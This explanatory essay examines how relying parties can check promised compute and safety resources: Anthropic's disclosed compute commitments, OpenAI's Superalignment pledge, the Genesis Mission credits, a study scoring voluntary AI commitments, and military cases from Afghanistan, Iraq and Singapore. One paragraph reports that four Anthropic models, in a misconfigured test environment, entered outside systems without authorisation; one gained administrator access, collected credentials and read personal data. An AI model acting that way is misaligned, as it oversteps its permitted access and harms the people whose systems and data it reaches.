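# Checking Promised Compute and Safety Resources Before Relying on Them

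## What is promised, and what it means to rely on it

AI developers plan much of their work around computers, money and people that another organisation has promised but not yet supplied. For example, a developer might schedule the safety testing of its next model for March, on a cluster of machines that a cloud company expects to switch on in January. If the cluster starts up in May, the developer has to delay the model, fit the tests onto machines it already has, or release the model with less testing than planned. By then it may have announced a launch date and turned down other machines.

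The cloud company is the provider, the party that promises a resource. The developer is the relying party, because its plans depend on that resource. Reliance means taking a step that is hard to reverse on the assumption that the resource will arrive. The developer goes from hoping for a January opening to relying on it when it turns down the other machines. One organisation can be both a provider and a relying party. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, relies on Google for chips, its own safety researchers rely on Anthropic for a share of them, and Google relies on Anthropic to pay.

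### Kinds of promise

The largest promises by value are for capacity that cloud and chip companies sell to developers, who buy it early. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. Buying too little could send customers to competitors, and buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said that Anthropic guards against overbuying by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

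Running short of compute is expensive too. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to the $5 billion of short-term compute. The company buys short-term compute, usually at a higher unit cost, when demand exceeds the capacity it has booked. A data centre that opens late would cause the same kind of shortfall.

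Other promises involve no sale. A developer may promise compute to its own safety team, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment effort. Companies also give credits, meaning prepaid computing time, to government institutes and university researchers. Because these recipients pay nothing, they can't withhold payment if the compute never comes.

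The developer can also receive help. Outside evaluators test its models, and other firms supply testing tools or isolated computer environments where a model can attempt dangerous tasks without affecting real systems. The amount of this help matters less than whether the people or the environment suit the job.

### The delivery chain

A promised resource passes through a delivery chain before it can be used: it is announced, contracted, built and powered, accepted, and allocated to the party relying on it.

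An announcement is a statement of intent, usually with a round number. In November 2025 Anthropic said it would buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with up to one gigawatt of it on Nvidia systems, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported. The contract term began only in November 2026, and by then the minimum was $44.9 billion, more than the announced $30 billion. Parties can also settle on less than they announced, or never sign.

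A signed contract gives the relying party rights, but what it promises may not exist yet. Anthropic has an agreement worth about $41.3 billion with Lambda, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. Either side can end $34.9 billion of it, more than four-fifths, if Lambda does not secure the lease on the facility in time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

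Suppliers still have to build or procure the capacity they have sold, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes of the same deals. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which summarizes a Fortune report, Anthropic warns investors that permit problems, legal challenges and supply-chain disruption could delay power connections. Without power, a data center is unusable even after its chips are installed. Anthropic also warns of shortages of chips and equipment.

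Machines that have power may still not work properly, so a resource counts as delivered only after it passes an agreed test, called an acceptance test. Under Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a data-centre company, Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. If the test is too short or too easy, the customer accepts machines that later break down under its real workload.

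Allocation comes last, and outsiders can see very little of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The outlet estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Safety testing is included in these figures but not listed separately. The company also says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so a safety team may have to compete with paying customers and training runs even after every supplier has delivered in full.

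### Nameplate and usable capacity

Nameplate capacity is the quantity a provider states, in megawatts, chips, dollars or staff. Usable capacity is the amount the relying party can use for its purpose on a given date, and it can differ widely from the nameplate figure.

Suppose a provider promises a developer 10,000 chips by 1 March, and the developer promises its safety team a tenth of whatever arrives. The team's tests need 1,000 chips for 14 days, so it books two weeks. On 1 March the site has power for 6,000 chips, of which 5,400 pass the acceptance test. The team's tenth is now 540 chips, and the same tests take 26 days. If the launch date stays put, the team gets through little more than half of them. (Any test that needs all 1,000 chips at once cannot run at all.)

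The developer did exactly what it promised, and the provider is only late with part of an order. The mistake was planning on 10,000 chips. Derating means reducing nameplate capacity to the amount that experience and testing support. A team that had derated the order to 5,400 chips would have booked nearly four weeks at the start.

### Three ways a promise fails

A provider may be unable to deliver because the grid connection is late, chips are short, or a lease falls through. Permits, power connections, and equipment on site help show whether it can deliver, as does the base rate, which is the share of comparable past promises that providers kept, or kept on time. Independent evidence, which the provider neither produced nor controls, counts for more than the provider's own progress reports, because a provider that is running late has reasons to sound confident. Inability to deliver is not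 always a breach, because many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses or delays performance when events outside a party's control prevent it.

A provider may also be able to deliver and choose not to. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and Anthropic has told investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, also quotes a warning about compute being "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". The useful evidence about this risk is the contract's penalties and exit terms, and what the provider would earn elsewhere. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement, for example, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Photographs of a finished data centre don't help, because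 in a tight market a finished site, if anything, gives the provider more to gain by selling the capacity to somebody else.

A take-or-pay term, which is common in these agreements, requires the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it agreed to, it must pay Google the difference. The term is only indirect evidence that Anthropic will have the chips, though it is good evidence that Google will have the revenue.

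Finally, the resource can arrive on time but be unfit for its purpose. Anthropic's prospectus describes a third-party test environment that allowed internet access despite instructions prohibiting it. The Indian Express (2026) reports that four Anthropic models then got into real outside systems without authorisation, during exercises lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blames a misconfigured environment and says it found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. This is the customer's account, and the supplier's might differ.

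This environment would have counted as delivered on any delivery schedule. Someone could have found the fault by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the exercises began, but a site visit or a close reading of the contract would not have exposed it. Anthropic later suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises, so it also lost testing time because the environment was unfit.

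### How much Anthropic has committed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, does not give the total amount of compute the company has promised to buy, though it should have. The table of contractual obligations was completely blank, as it had been in the first confidential filing and five amendments, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Reporters added up the deals themselves and got totals ranging from $417 billion to $807 billion.

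The top figure is the easiest to rebuild. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, give the New York Times's tally of up to $807 billion. The deals that Tom's Hardware lists from the prospectus come to the same sum if one takes the top of the only range:

| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about 161.2 | No exit except on default |
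| Google | at least 114.5 | Minimum due regardless of use |
| Amazon | at least 110 | Minimum due regardless of use |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | Exit only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | Cancellable on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | Payable only on delivery and acceptance |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | $34.9bn depends on a site lease |
| AMD | over 20 | No fixed dollar commitment |
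| Google and others, 2028–2031 | 125–150 | Estimate; depends on capacity made available |

The commitments in the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft rows add up to about $431 billion, and Anthropic can leave them only if the supplier fails in some way. The remaining $376 billion, approximately, depends on a delivery, a lease, a notice period or a price still to be fixed. For this reason, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating the full $807 billion as fixed liabilities.

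Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counts "at least $475 billion" in cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. The lower figure matches the total of the Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda rows. But "at least" is too strong, because that total uses the maximum amounts for SpaceXAI and Nscale.

The $417 billion comes from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which describes it as the minimum Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and adds that cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double it. UA.News reports that Anthropic was already bound to the full $417 billion on 31 December 2025. That can hardly be right, since the company's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, were only about $55 billion at that date, and the Google and Amazon terms in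 the table start in April and May 2026. Anthropic more likely signed the agreements later. The $417 billion is also not simply the firm part of the $807 billion, because some of the agreements behind the $417 billion last up to 20 years and nothing in the table runs past 2036.

An older figure of $518 billion was also still circulating. It comes from the draft Reuters saw in September, which covered six partners and had smaller amounts for Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic described about 80% of that sum as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom obligations in the draft make up almost exactly that share.

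Anthropic supplied the missing figures on 2 November, and the total was higher than any of the tallies. The National Law Review reports an aggregate of $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. An amendment on 10 November raised the aggregate to $900.9 billion.

The $807 billion included deals without fixed amounts, which the official total excludes. Without the AMD row and the 2028–2031 estimate, the named deals come to about $637 billion, so the reporters' lists left out at least $258 billion of what Anthropic disclosed a week later. Part of the difference may be the $125.2 billion of lease payments that UA.News mentions for data centres Anthropic is arranging more directly, although these could overlap with the Broadcom leases. Some of the difference is also because the official figure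 runs to 2045.

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and about half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The suppliers' plans therefore depend heavily on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn.

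All of these totals are in dollars. Tom's Hardware notes that the prospectus gives no gigawatt figures and no percentage split between types of chip. An outsider therefore cannot work out from the $900.9 billion how many machines will be working on a given date. A larger total may mean more chips, more expensive chips or longer leases.

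## Whether the wording of a promise can be checked

A promise can be checked only if someone could later show that the provider had broken it. If every possible delivery, including none at all this year, would be consistent with the promise, a relying party can't plan on it, even if the provider made it sincerely. Nobody can check a dollar total by counting machines. Percentages, gigawatts and credits have other problems, and a relying party can find most of them by reading the promise closely, before it visits a building site or asks for a contract.

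### What a provider has to state

| Item | What the provider has to state |
|---|---|
| Unit | Chips, chip-hours, megawatts, or dollars at a given price |
| Denominator and its date | For a percentage, the total it is a share of, and the day of the count |
| Delivery period | First and last dates, and how much is due in each year or quarter |
| Hardware generation | The model of chip, or a minimum performance |
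| Priority against other uses | Whether the recipient keeps the resource when customers or training runs need it |
| Who decides allocation | A named person or body |
| Funding | Whose budget pays, and whether the money is already in it |
| Right to amend | Who may change or cancel the promise, and with how much notice |
| Evidence owed | Which records the provider must show, to whom and how often |

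A cloud company could cover all of this in a paragraph. It might promise a university 500 chips of a named model from 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2028, free of charge and funded from a budget it has already approved. It would give up any right to reclaim the chips for paying customers, name the university's head of computing as the person who divides them up, and let the university download a usage log every month. The promise needs no denominator because it is a number of chips, not a percentage. If 430 chips are running on 1 April, both sides know the company is 70 short.

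Public promises about AI resources rarely look like this.

### OpenAI's pledge to Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months.

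That same month, Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to a fifth of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI's leadership set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the pledged share. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips between budget meetings, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

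The sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, so a reader can't judge how much each of them saw. They also disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and one said that it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their claim of a shortage. According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

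It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had settled what the 20% meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant "20% each year for four years", 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 machines in July 2023. If the pledge meant 20% each year, the team would have 20 machines for four years, or 80 machine-years. If it meant 5% each year, the team would have 5 machines for four years, or 20 machine-years. The wording fits both readings, though the first total is four times the second. If the pledge also allowed most of the compute to come in the final year, OpenAI could give the team one or two machines until July 2026 and still be on schedule.

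The denominator matters just as much, because OpenAI tied the 20% to a stock of compute on one date while its fleet kept growing. If the fleet triples every year, which is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic and not a figure from OpenAI, the pledged machines shrink quickly as a share of the whole:

| | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
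| 20 machines as a share of it | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 machines as a share of it | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. On this assumption, and on the most generous reading, OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full and still given the team less than 1% of its machines three years later.

The New Yorker's 1–2% figure has the same gap, at least in Tech Brew's summary, which doesn't say what the percentage is a share of. A 2023 fleet of 100 machines that triples yearly would have grown to about 250 by May 2024, and one or two per cent of that is 2.5 to 5 machines. If the team was owed 20 machines, it got at most a quarter of them, but if it was owed 5, the upper end would be all of them. If the percentage is of the 2023 stock, the team had one or two machines, which could be consistent with the promise only on the back-loaded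 reading. Any of these figures would be worse if the hardware was old, and OpenAI had not said which generation of chip the team would get.

"Secured" is also ambiguous. It could mean only the machines OpenAI was already using in July 2023, or also capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. Counting future capacity would make the 20% a larger amount of compute, but some of that compute would not have existed yet.

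In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety" over multiple years. It said the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding it.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that it expected many teams to contribute. But the purpose it gave was the alignment of superintelligence, and "AI safety" is much broader. Work on making today's chatbot refuse harmful requests would count under the letter but hardly fits the announcement. The period had also changed from four years to "multi-year". The recipient of a promise is worth checking even when it seems obvious, because a year after this announcement OpenAI and most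 of its readers disagreed about who the recipient was.

The promise was also internal to OpenAI, and the employees who received it had no contract for the compute and no practical way to get it elsewhere. The executives who had to find the 20% also decided, every quarter, what else to use it for. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue for its share, so the pledge's value to the team depended largely on his standing with the leadership. They also said that he played no part in directing the team after November 2023.

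There is good evidence that the team got much less compute than it expected, but weak evidence that OpenAI breached its pledge, mostly because of how the pledge was worded. The four years do not end until July 2027, and the pledge did not require OpenAI to report how much compute it had used or for what. A safety team that receives such a pledge should treat it as a statement of intent and plan on the compute in its approved budget for the current quarter.

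### A smaller percentage can be more compute

In September 2026 OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that it had moved 5–10% of its compute to safety. That is a smaller percentage than the 20% it pledged in 2023, but it could be more compute. If OpenAI had 100 machines in July 2023 and its fleet tripled every year, 5% of the fleet in July 2026 would be 135 machines, nearly seven times the 20 in the most generous reading of the 2023 pledge. At 10% it would be 270, more than the whole fleet in July 2023.

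The two percentages can't be compared without the totals behind them. A planner would also want to know whether the 5–10% is in addition to what safety teams already had, and what counts as safety. Alignment research, monitoring and work on containing models could all qualify, and compute for one doesn't help a team working on another. The range is also wide enough that a project sized for 10% would take twice as long at 5%.

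OpenAI was also describing something it had done, which is better than a forecast but is weak evidence of how long the compute will stay assigned to the same work. Superalignment's budget, for example, came up for review four times a year. OpenAI is the only source for the figure, so the figure is not independent evidence.

### Compute credits for the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme, led by the Department of Energy, to use AI in scientific research. At a science summit on 8 October 2026, the administration announced that eleven companies had pledged the programme $2.4 billion in tools and compute credits. The White House released a fact sheet with the announcement, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026).

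MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists pledges that add up to the total in its title: $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, $100 million each from AMP and Emerald AI, and $50 million each from Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron. The recipients are more than 15 federal agencies. But The Vanguard USA points out that the White House did not give the delivery period, the split among agencies, or how the dollar values were calculated.

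Some of this is available from the companies, and their terms differ enough that the total means very little. Nvidia's pledge is the largest, at over 40% of the $2.4 billion, and the hardest to define. Its announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) describes "commitments valued at $1 billion" over five years, divided among support for universities, investments in American quantum computing, and support for cloud companies that serve the government. It gives no amount for any of the three, and only some of the total is likely to reach a federal scientist as computing time.

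Anthropic's $150 million commitment runs for three years and covers access to its Claude models, its coding tool and credits for running the models from other software, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. The company will also provide training and technical help. Model access can help a scientist analyse papers or write code, but it doesn't provide the chips needed to run a fusion simulation.

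Amazon's terms are the clearest. MeriTalk reports that Amazon's cloud division will give "up to" $50 million in credits over three years, that researchers have to submit proposals, and that the selected projects get credits on existing contracts. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so Amazon could keep its promise with far less than $50 million if few proposals succeed. An agency without an Amazon contract would presumably have to get one first.

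How many chips a dollar credit buys also depends on the price. At $4 per chip-hour, the full $50 million would keep about 480 chips running non-stop for three years, and at $2.50 about 760. (Both prices are invented.) If the provider raises its prices, the same credit buys less. A credit also normally pays for capacity without reserving it, so when chips are scarce its holder may have to wait behind customers who booked in advance.

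The running totals are no easier to follow. At least seven of the eleven companies had already signed memorandums of understanding with the Energy Department in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). A company could qualify for a memorandum by expressing interest. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in committed support from partners, which combined compute credits, models, expertise, research partnerships and cash. If all of October's $2.4 billion were new, the total would have exceeded $3.2 billion.

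Yet in November Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told an audience in Chicago that its projects had "secured $2.5 billion" in computing and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The October figure probably includes some of the July one, or Gil was counting something else. "Secured" can't mean delivered, because the October pledges were only weeks old and at least three run for three to five years.

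An agency that wants to use this compute should ignore the $2.4 billion figure and ask each company for an award letter with an amount, a start date, an expiry date and a price list. It should not count on any of the compute until it has such a letter.

### Clear promises without money or obligation behind them

A promise can specify exactly what a provider will deliver without binding the provider to deliver it. In October 2023 the British government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale computer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations per second. The promise specified the host university, the level of performance and a price of about £800 million. In August 2024 a new government shelved the computer, along with £500 million for other AI computing, and said that its predecessor had announced the projects without providing the money. By then the University of Edinburgh had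 reportedly spent £31 million on a building to house the computer.

The government revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A researcher who had planned on the original machine would have correctly expected Edinburgh to be promised a national supercomputer, but would have been wrong by at least a year about when work on it could go ahead.

Funding was the weak item, because a minister's announcement does not put money in a department's budget, and an election can change who controls that budget. The university could have asked whether the Treasury had approved the full sum, and for which years. If it had not, the university could still have decided to build, knowing that it was risking £31 million on a future spending decision.

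Nvidia and OpenAI were more specific still in the letter of intent they announced in September 2025. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as each gigawatt came into use. The companies scheduled the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of hardware.

The letter between Nvidia and OpenAI did not oblige either company to go ahead with the staged $100 billion investment. Two months later, Nvidia told its investors there was no assurance that the parties would sign a definitive agreement. In February 2026 it instead invested $30 billion in a new OpenAI funding round. The letter was still some evidence of what the companies wanted, since OpenAI received a large investment and continued to buy Nvidia's systems. But anyone who had treated the $100 billion as settled,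 such as a lender or a landowner, would have expected more than three times what Nvidia invested.

Signed contracts can also leave room to deliver less than promised, through exit rights or a duty only to make "best reasonable efforts". A letter of intent leaves the party making the promise free to change or abandon it. The numbers in the letter were detailed enough to look like a commitment, but a reader who checked only the numbers would have missed the term that mattered, the right to amend.

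### Scoring promises from public documents

The cases so far are single promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check a whole set. In 2023 and 2024 sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI, covering matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model.)

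The commitments included no test for whether a company had met them, so the researchers wrote one. They used the commitments' wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored each company on each indicator, for a total of 480 decisions. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

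The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. Protection of model weights had the worst result of the eight, an average of 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average in one place. That can't be right: if eleven of sixteen companies have zero and nobody has more than two of the three points, the average can't exceed 20.8%.)

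Two of the researchers, using the same documents and indicators, scored every item independently and agreed on about 76% of them before discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to uncertainty about how they apply to each company. The agreement rate is probably the most useful number in the paper for anyone drafting a promise, because a provider and a relying party, with money at stake, will disagree at least as often.

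The scores can understate what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required a company to publish anything, so a company could do all the rest in private and score close to zero on them. This is most likely with the security of model weights, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. A zero there could mean either no protection or good protection that the company doesn't disclose. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that a search can miss documents that companies have buried or withdrawn.

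The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for marking audio and images as AI-made, but half of the sixteen companies earned their points by not making models that generate either. The average among the other eight was about 84%. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that worked against it. They could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

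OpenAI's 83% illustrates both problems. The scoring covered documents up to December 2024, including the months when, by Kahn's account, OpenAI was refusing its Superalignment team compute, and the month when it disbanded the team. OpenAI still earned the point for advancing safety research. It had published such research, so the point was fair, but the indicator does not measure how much of the promised compute the researchers got. OpenAI missed the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which required documents showing that a team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, though other companies may have well-funded teams and not have published the details.

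For these reasons, the 53% measures how much of the companies' promises an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents at the end of 2024, not the chance that an AI company will keep its word. A relying party that finds a zero must ask for private evidence, and it can make its reliance conditional on getting some.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and that they suit the kind of company signing them. They also recommend that companies publish a report on what they did, for example six months after signing. Governments could have asked for all three with little effort in 2023, and again in September 2026, when six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A six-month report would have been due in January 2024, while the Superalignment team still existed. It would not have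 given the team its chips, but OpenAI would have had to say what the promised 20% was a share of.

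## How allied and partner armies came to be overestimated

Progress reports like those Wang and colleagues recommend help a relying party only if their figures are right. Governments that relied on other countries' forces often had regular reports or repeated assurances, but some still expected far more soldiers or ships than arrived.

An army's reported strength tends to exceed its real strength for ordinary reasons. A commander who draws pay for 600 soldiers but has 400 can pocket the difference. An adviser who goes home in nine months wants to hand over a unit that has improved. It is easy to count rifles issued and recruits trained but hard to tell whether a battalion would hold a road under attack, so assessors use the counts to judge fighting ability. If the ratings still look poor, officials can redefine the grades. The country relying on the army may also want good ratings, since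 they let it bring its own troops home.

### The Afghan forces

All of this happened in Afghanistan, where the United States allocated nearly $90 billion over two decades to build an army and police force that could fight without foreign help. The fullest account comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created to audit the American effort. While SIGAR was preparing *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), the Pentagon and the State Department denied it access to their staff and mostly declined to answer its questions. SIGAR therefore relied on its own earlier audits and on interviews, some of them with former Afghan officials who had reasons to blame Washington. The Pentagon disputed some of the report's conclusions.

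On paper, the Afghan force had 300,000 members, according to Task & Purpose. An older official figure was 352,000, which SIGAR had described as unvalidated, according to emptywheel's *SIGAR* (2013). Officials kept raising the targets before the forces had met the previous ones. The police had 93,809 members in November 2009 and were supposed to reach 134,000 by October 2011, a rise of 43%. The police lost about a fifth of their members every year, and the army lost about a third. At that rate, an army of 180,000 has to recruit about 60,000 soldiers a year to stay the same size.

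Some Afghan soldiers and police existed only on the payroll. SIGAR estimates that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify. Many real soldiers had no bank account and got their pay in cash through middlemen, who sometimes kept as much as half of it. When the force collapsed, no one could say how many people had been in it, because the Pentagon had tracked personnel with inadequate systems, often by hand.

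From 2005 to 2010 the US military graded Afghan units on a four-level scale called Capability Milestones, which measured only inputs and outputs and missed bad leadership and corruption. The scale also gave units a reason not to improve, because a better grade meant losing coalition support. In June 2010 SIGAR reported that the ratings were unreliable. PBS's *Rating System of Afghan Forces 'Not Reliable'* (2010) noted that the start of the American withdrawal, planned for July 2011, depended on security conditions in Afghanistan.

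The military had already brought in a new system that April, the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, and then kept changing its grades:

| Date | Highest grade | Second-lowest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Effective with advisors | Barely effective | Ineffective |
| July 2010 | Independent | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Ineffective |
| October 2010 | Independent | Developing | Established |
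| August 2011 | Independent with advisors | Developing with partners | Established |

The top grade in April 2010 is "independent with advisors" in SIGAR's text but "effective with advisors" in its chart. In October 2010, a unit near the bottom of the scale could go from "dependent on coalition forces" to "developing" without doing anything differently, and no unit could be rated "ineffective" any more. These changes made it impossible to follow a unit's progress over time, although some may have been sensible, and it is normal to adjust a new tool in its first few months. SIGAR concluded that the military used its rating systems to create an illusion of progress.

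Two more systems followed, in 2013 and 2015. The World (2016) reports that between April and July of one year, the number of regional police components rated "fully capable" of training fell from five out of 18 to two. It says the drop may have reflected a change in the method rather than in the police. NATO then classified the data.

All of these systems also rated Afghan units while they had American help. US forces carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, the most in at least a decade, and foreign contractors maintained the aircraft of the Afghan air force, which was not due to be self-sufficient until at least 2030. The United States cut back its airstrikes after signing an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, and withdrew the maintenance contractors in May 2021. On 31 July 2021, shortly before it lost the war, the Afghan air force still had 131 usable aircraft out of 162 (81%),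 but the army also needed them to carry ammunition, food and water because it could not move its stockpiles by road quickly enough.

Kabul fell on 15 August, nine days after the Taliban took their first provincial capital. Storch (2023), the Pentagon's inspector general, told Congress that the collapse came faster than US intelligence, the Afghan government or even the Taliban had expected. The Taliban's surprise suggests that wishful reporting was only part of the problem, since they had good reason to look for weakness. SIGAR's 2022 interim report called the American decision to withdraw the single most important factor, because it destroyed the Afghan forces' morale. Many of the soldiers who did exist stopped fighting once they no longer expected air support or trusted their government to pay them. Headcounts and ratings made while the Americans were still there could not have measured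 whether these soldiers would keep fighting after the Americans left.

### Why the warnings changed so little

SIGAR's 2010 audit was the first of several warnings. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) found that the new rating tool gave advisers no clear guidance on how much detail a rating needed to support it. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014) reported that the military would have to let Afghan units rate themselves as American troops left, and that the Pentagon had no plan for checking the results. After the drawdown, SIGAR head John Sopko told reporters that "we don't know as a government how well a job they can do", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unclear Picture on Afghan Forces Persists*.

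The warnings were public, but the people who received them had little reason to act on them. During the troop surge of 2009 to 2012, pressure to show gains led to selective or overly positive reports. General James Mattis told SIGAR, "Strategy, more than metrics, drove things." Advisers served for six to twelve months and could spend three of those months getting to know their Afghan counterparts, so few stayed long enough to see an earlier rating proved wrong. Criticism of the ratings could also lead to another rating system, which addressed the complaint without giving anyone a reason to slow the withdrawal.

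Accurate ratings might not have kept American troops in Afghanistan, because two presidents wanted to leave for other reasons. But the ratings could have changed how the United States withdrew, including how early it began evacuating people and how much equipment it kept sending.

The training mission depended on promises that other governments did not keep. In 2011 NATO's training command had only about half the staff it was supposed to have, partly because each member's government could change or withdraw its pledge. One American commander, Lieutenant General Richard Formica, told SIGAR that he never knew how many troops he would get until they arrived. The United States also fell short, filling about a third of the posts on its embedded training teams in 2008 and 2009.

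### Iraq in 2014

Iraq's army failed in a similar way. In June 2014, Islamic State captured Mosul, the country's second-largest city, from a much larger force. Officials told Reuters that the city should have had close to 25,000 soldiers and police but had 10,000 at best. That November, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi told parliament that a count made alongside the salary payments had found that 50,000 listed soldiers did not exist.

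The audit came five months after Mosul fell, although its method was simple and the government could have used it on any payday. Americans had seen signs of trouble in the Iraqi data years earlier. Stuart Bowen, who was the inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, told The World that Iraq's quarterly readiness reports sometimes had the same unexplained jumps as the Afghan ones.

### Britain's fleet for Singapore

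Britain's promise to Australia and New Zealand was different, because the ships existed and nobody had inflated their number. The doubt was whether Britain would be free to send them. After the First World War it built a naval base at Singapore but kept its main fleet in European waters. If Japan attacked, the fleet would sail east, and the garrison only had to hold out until it came. Planners called this time the "period before relief", and it kept getting longer:

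| Date | Period before relief |
|---|---|
| First estimate | 42 days |
| June 1937 | 70 days |
| By July 1939 | 90 days |
| Later in 1939 | 180 days |
| June 1940 | Britain says it can't send a fleet |

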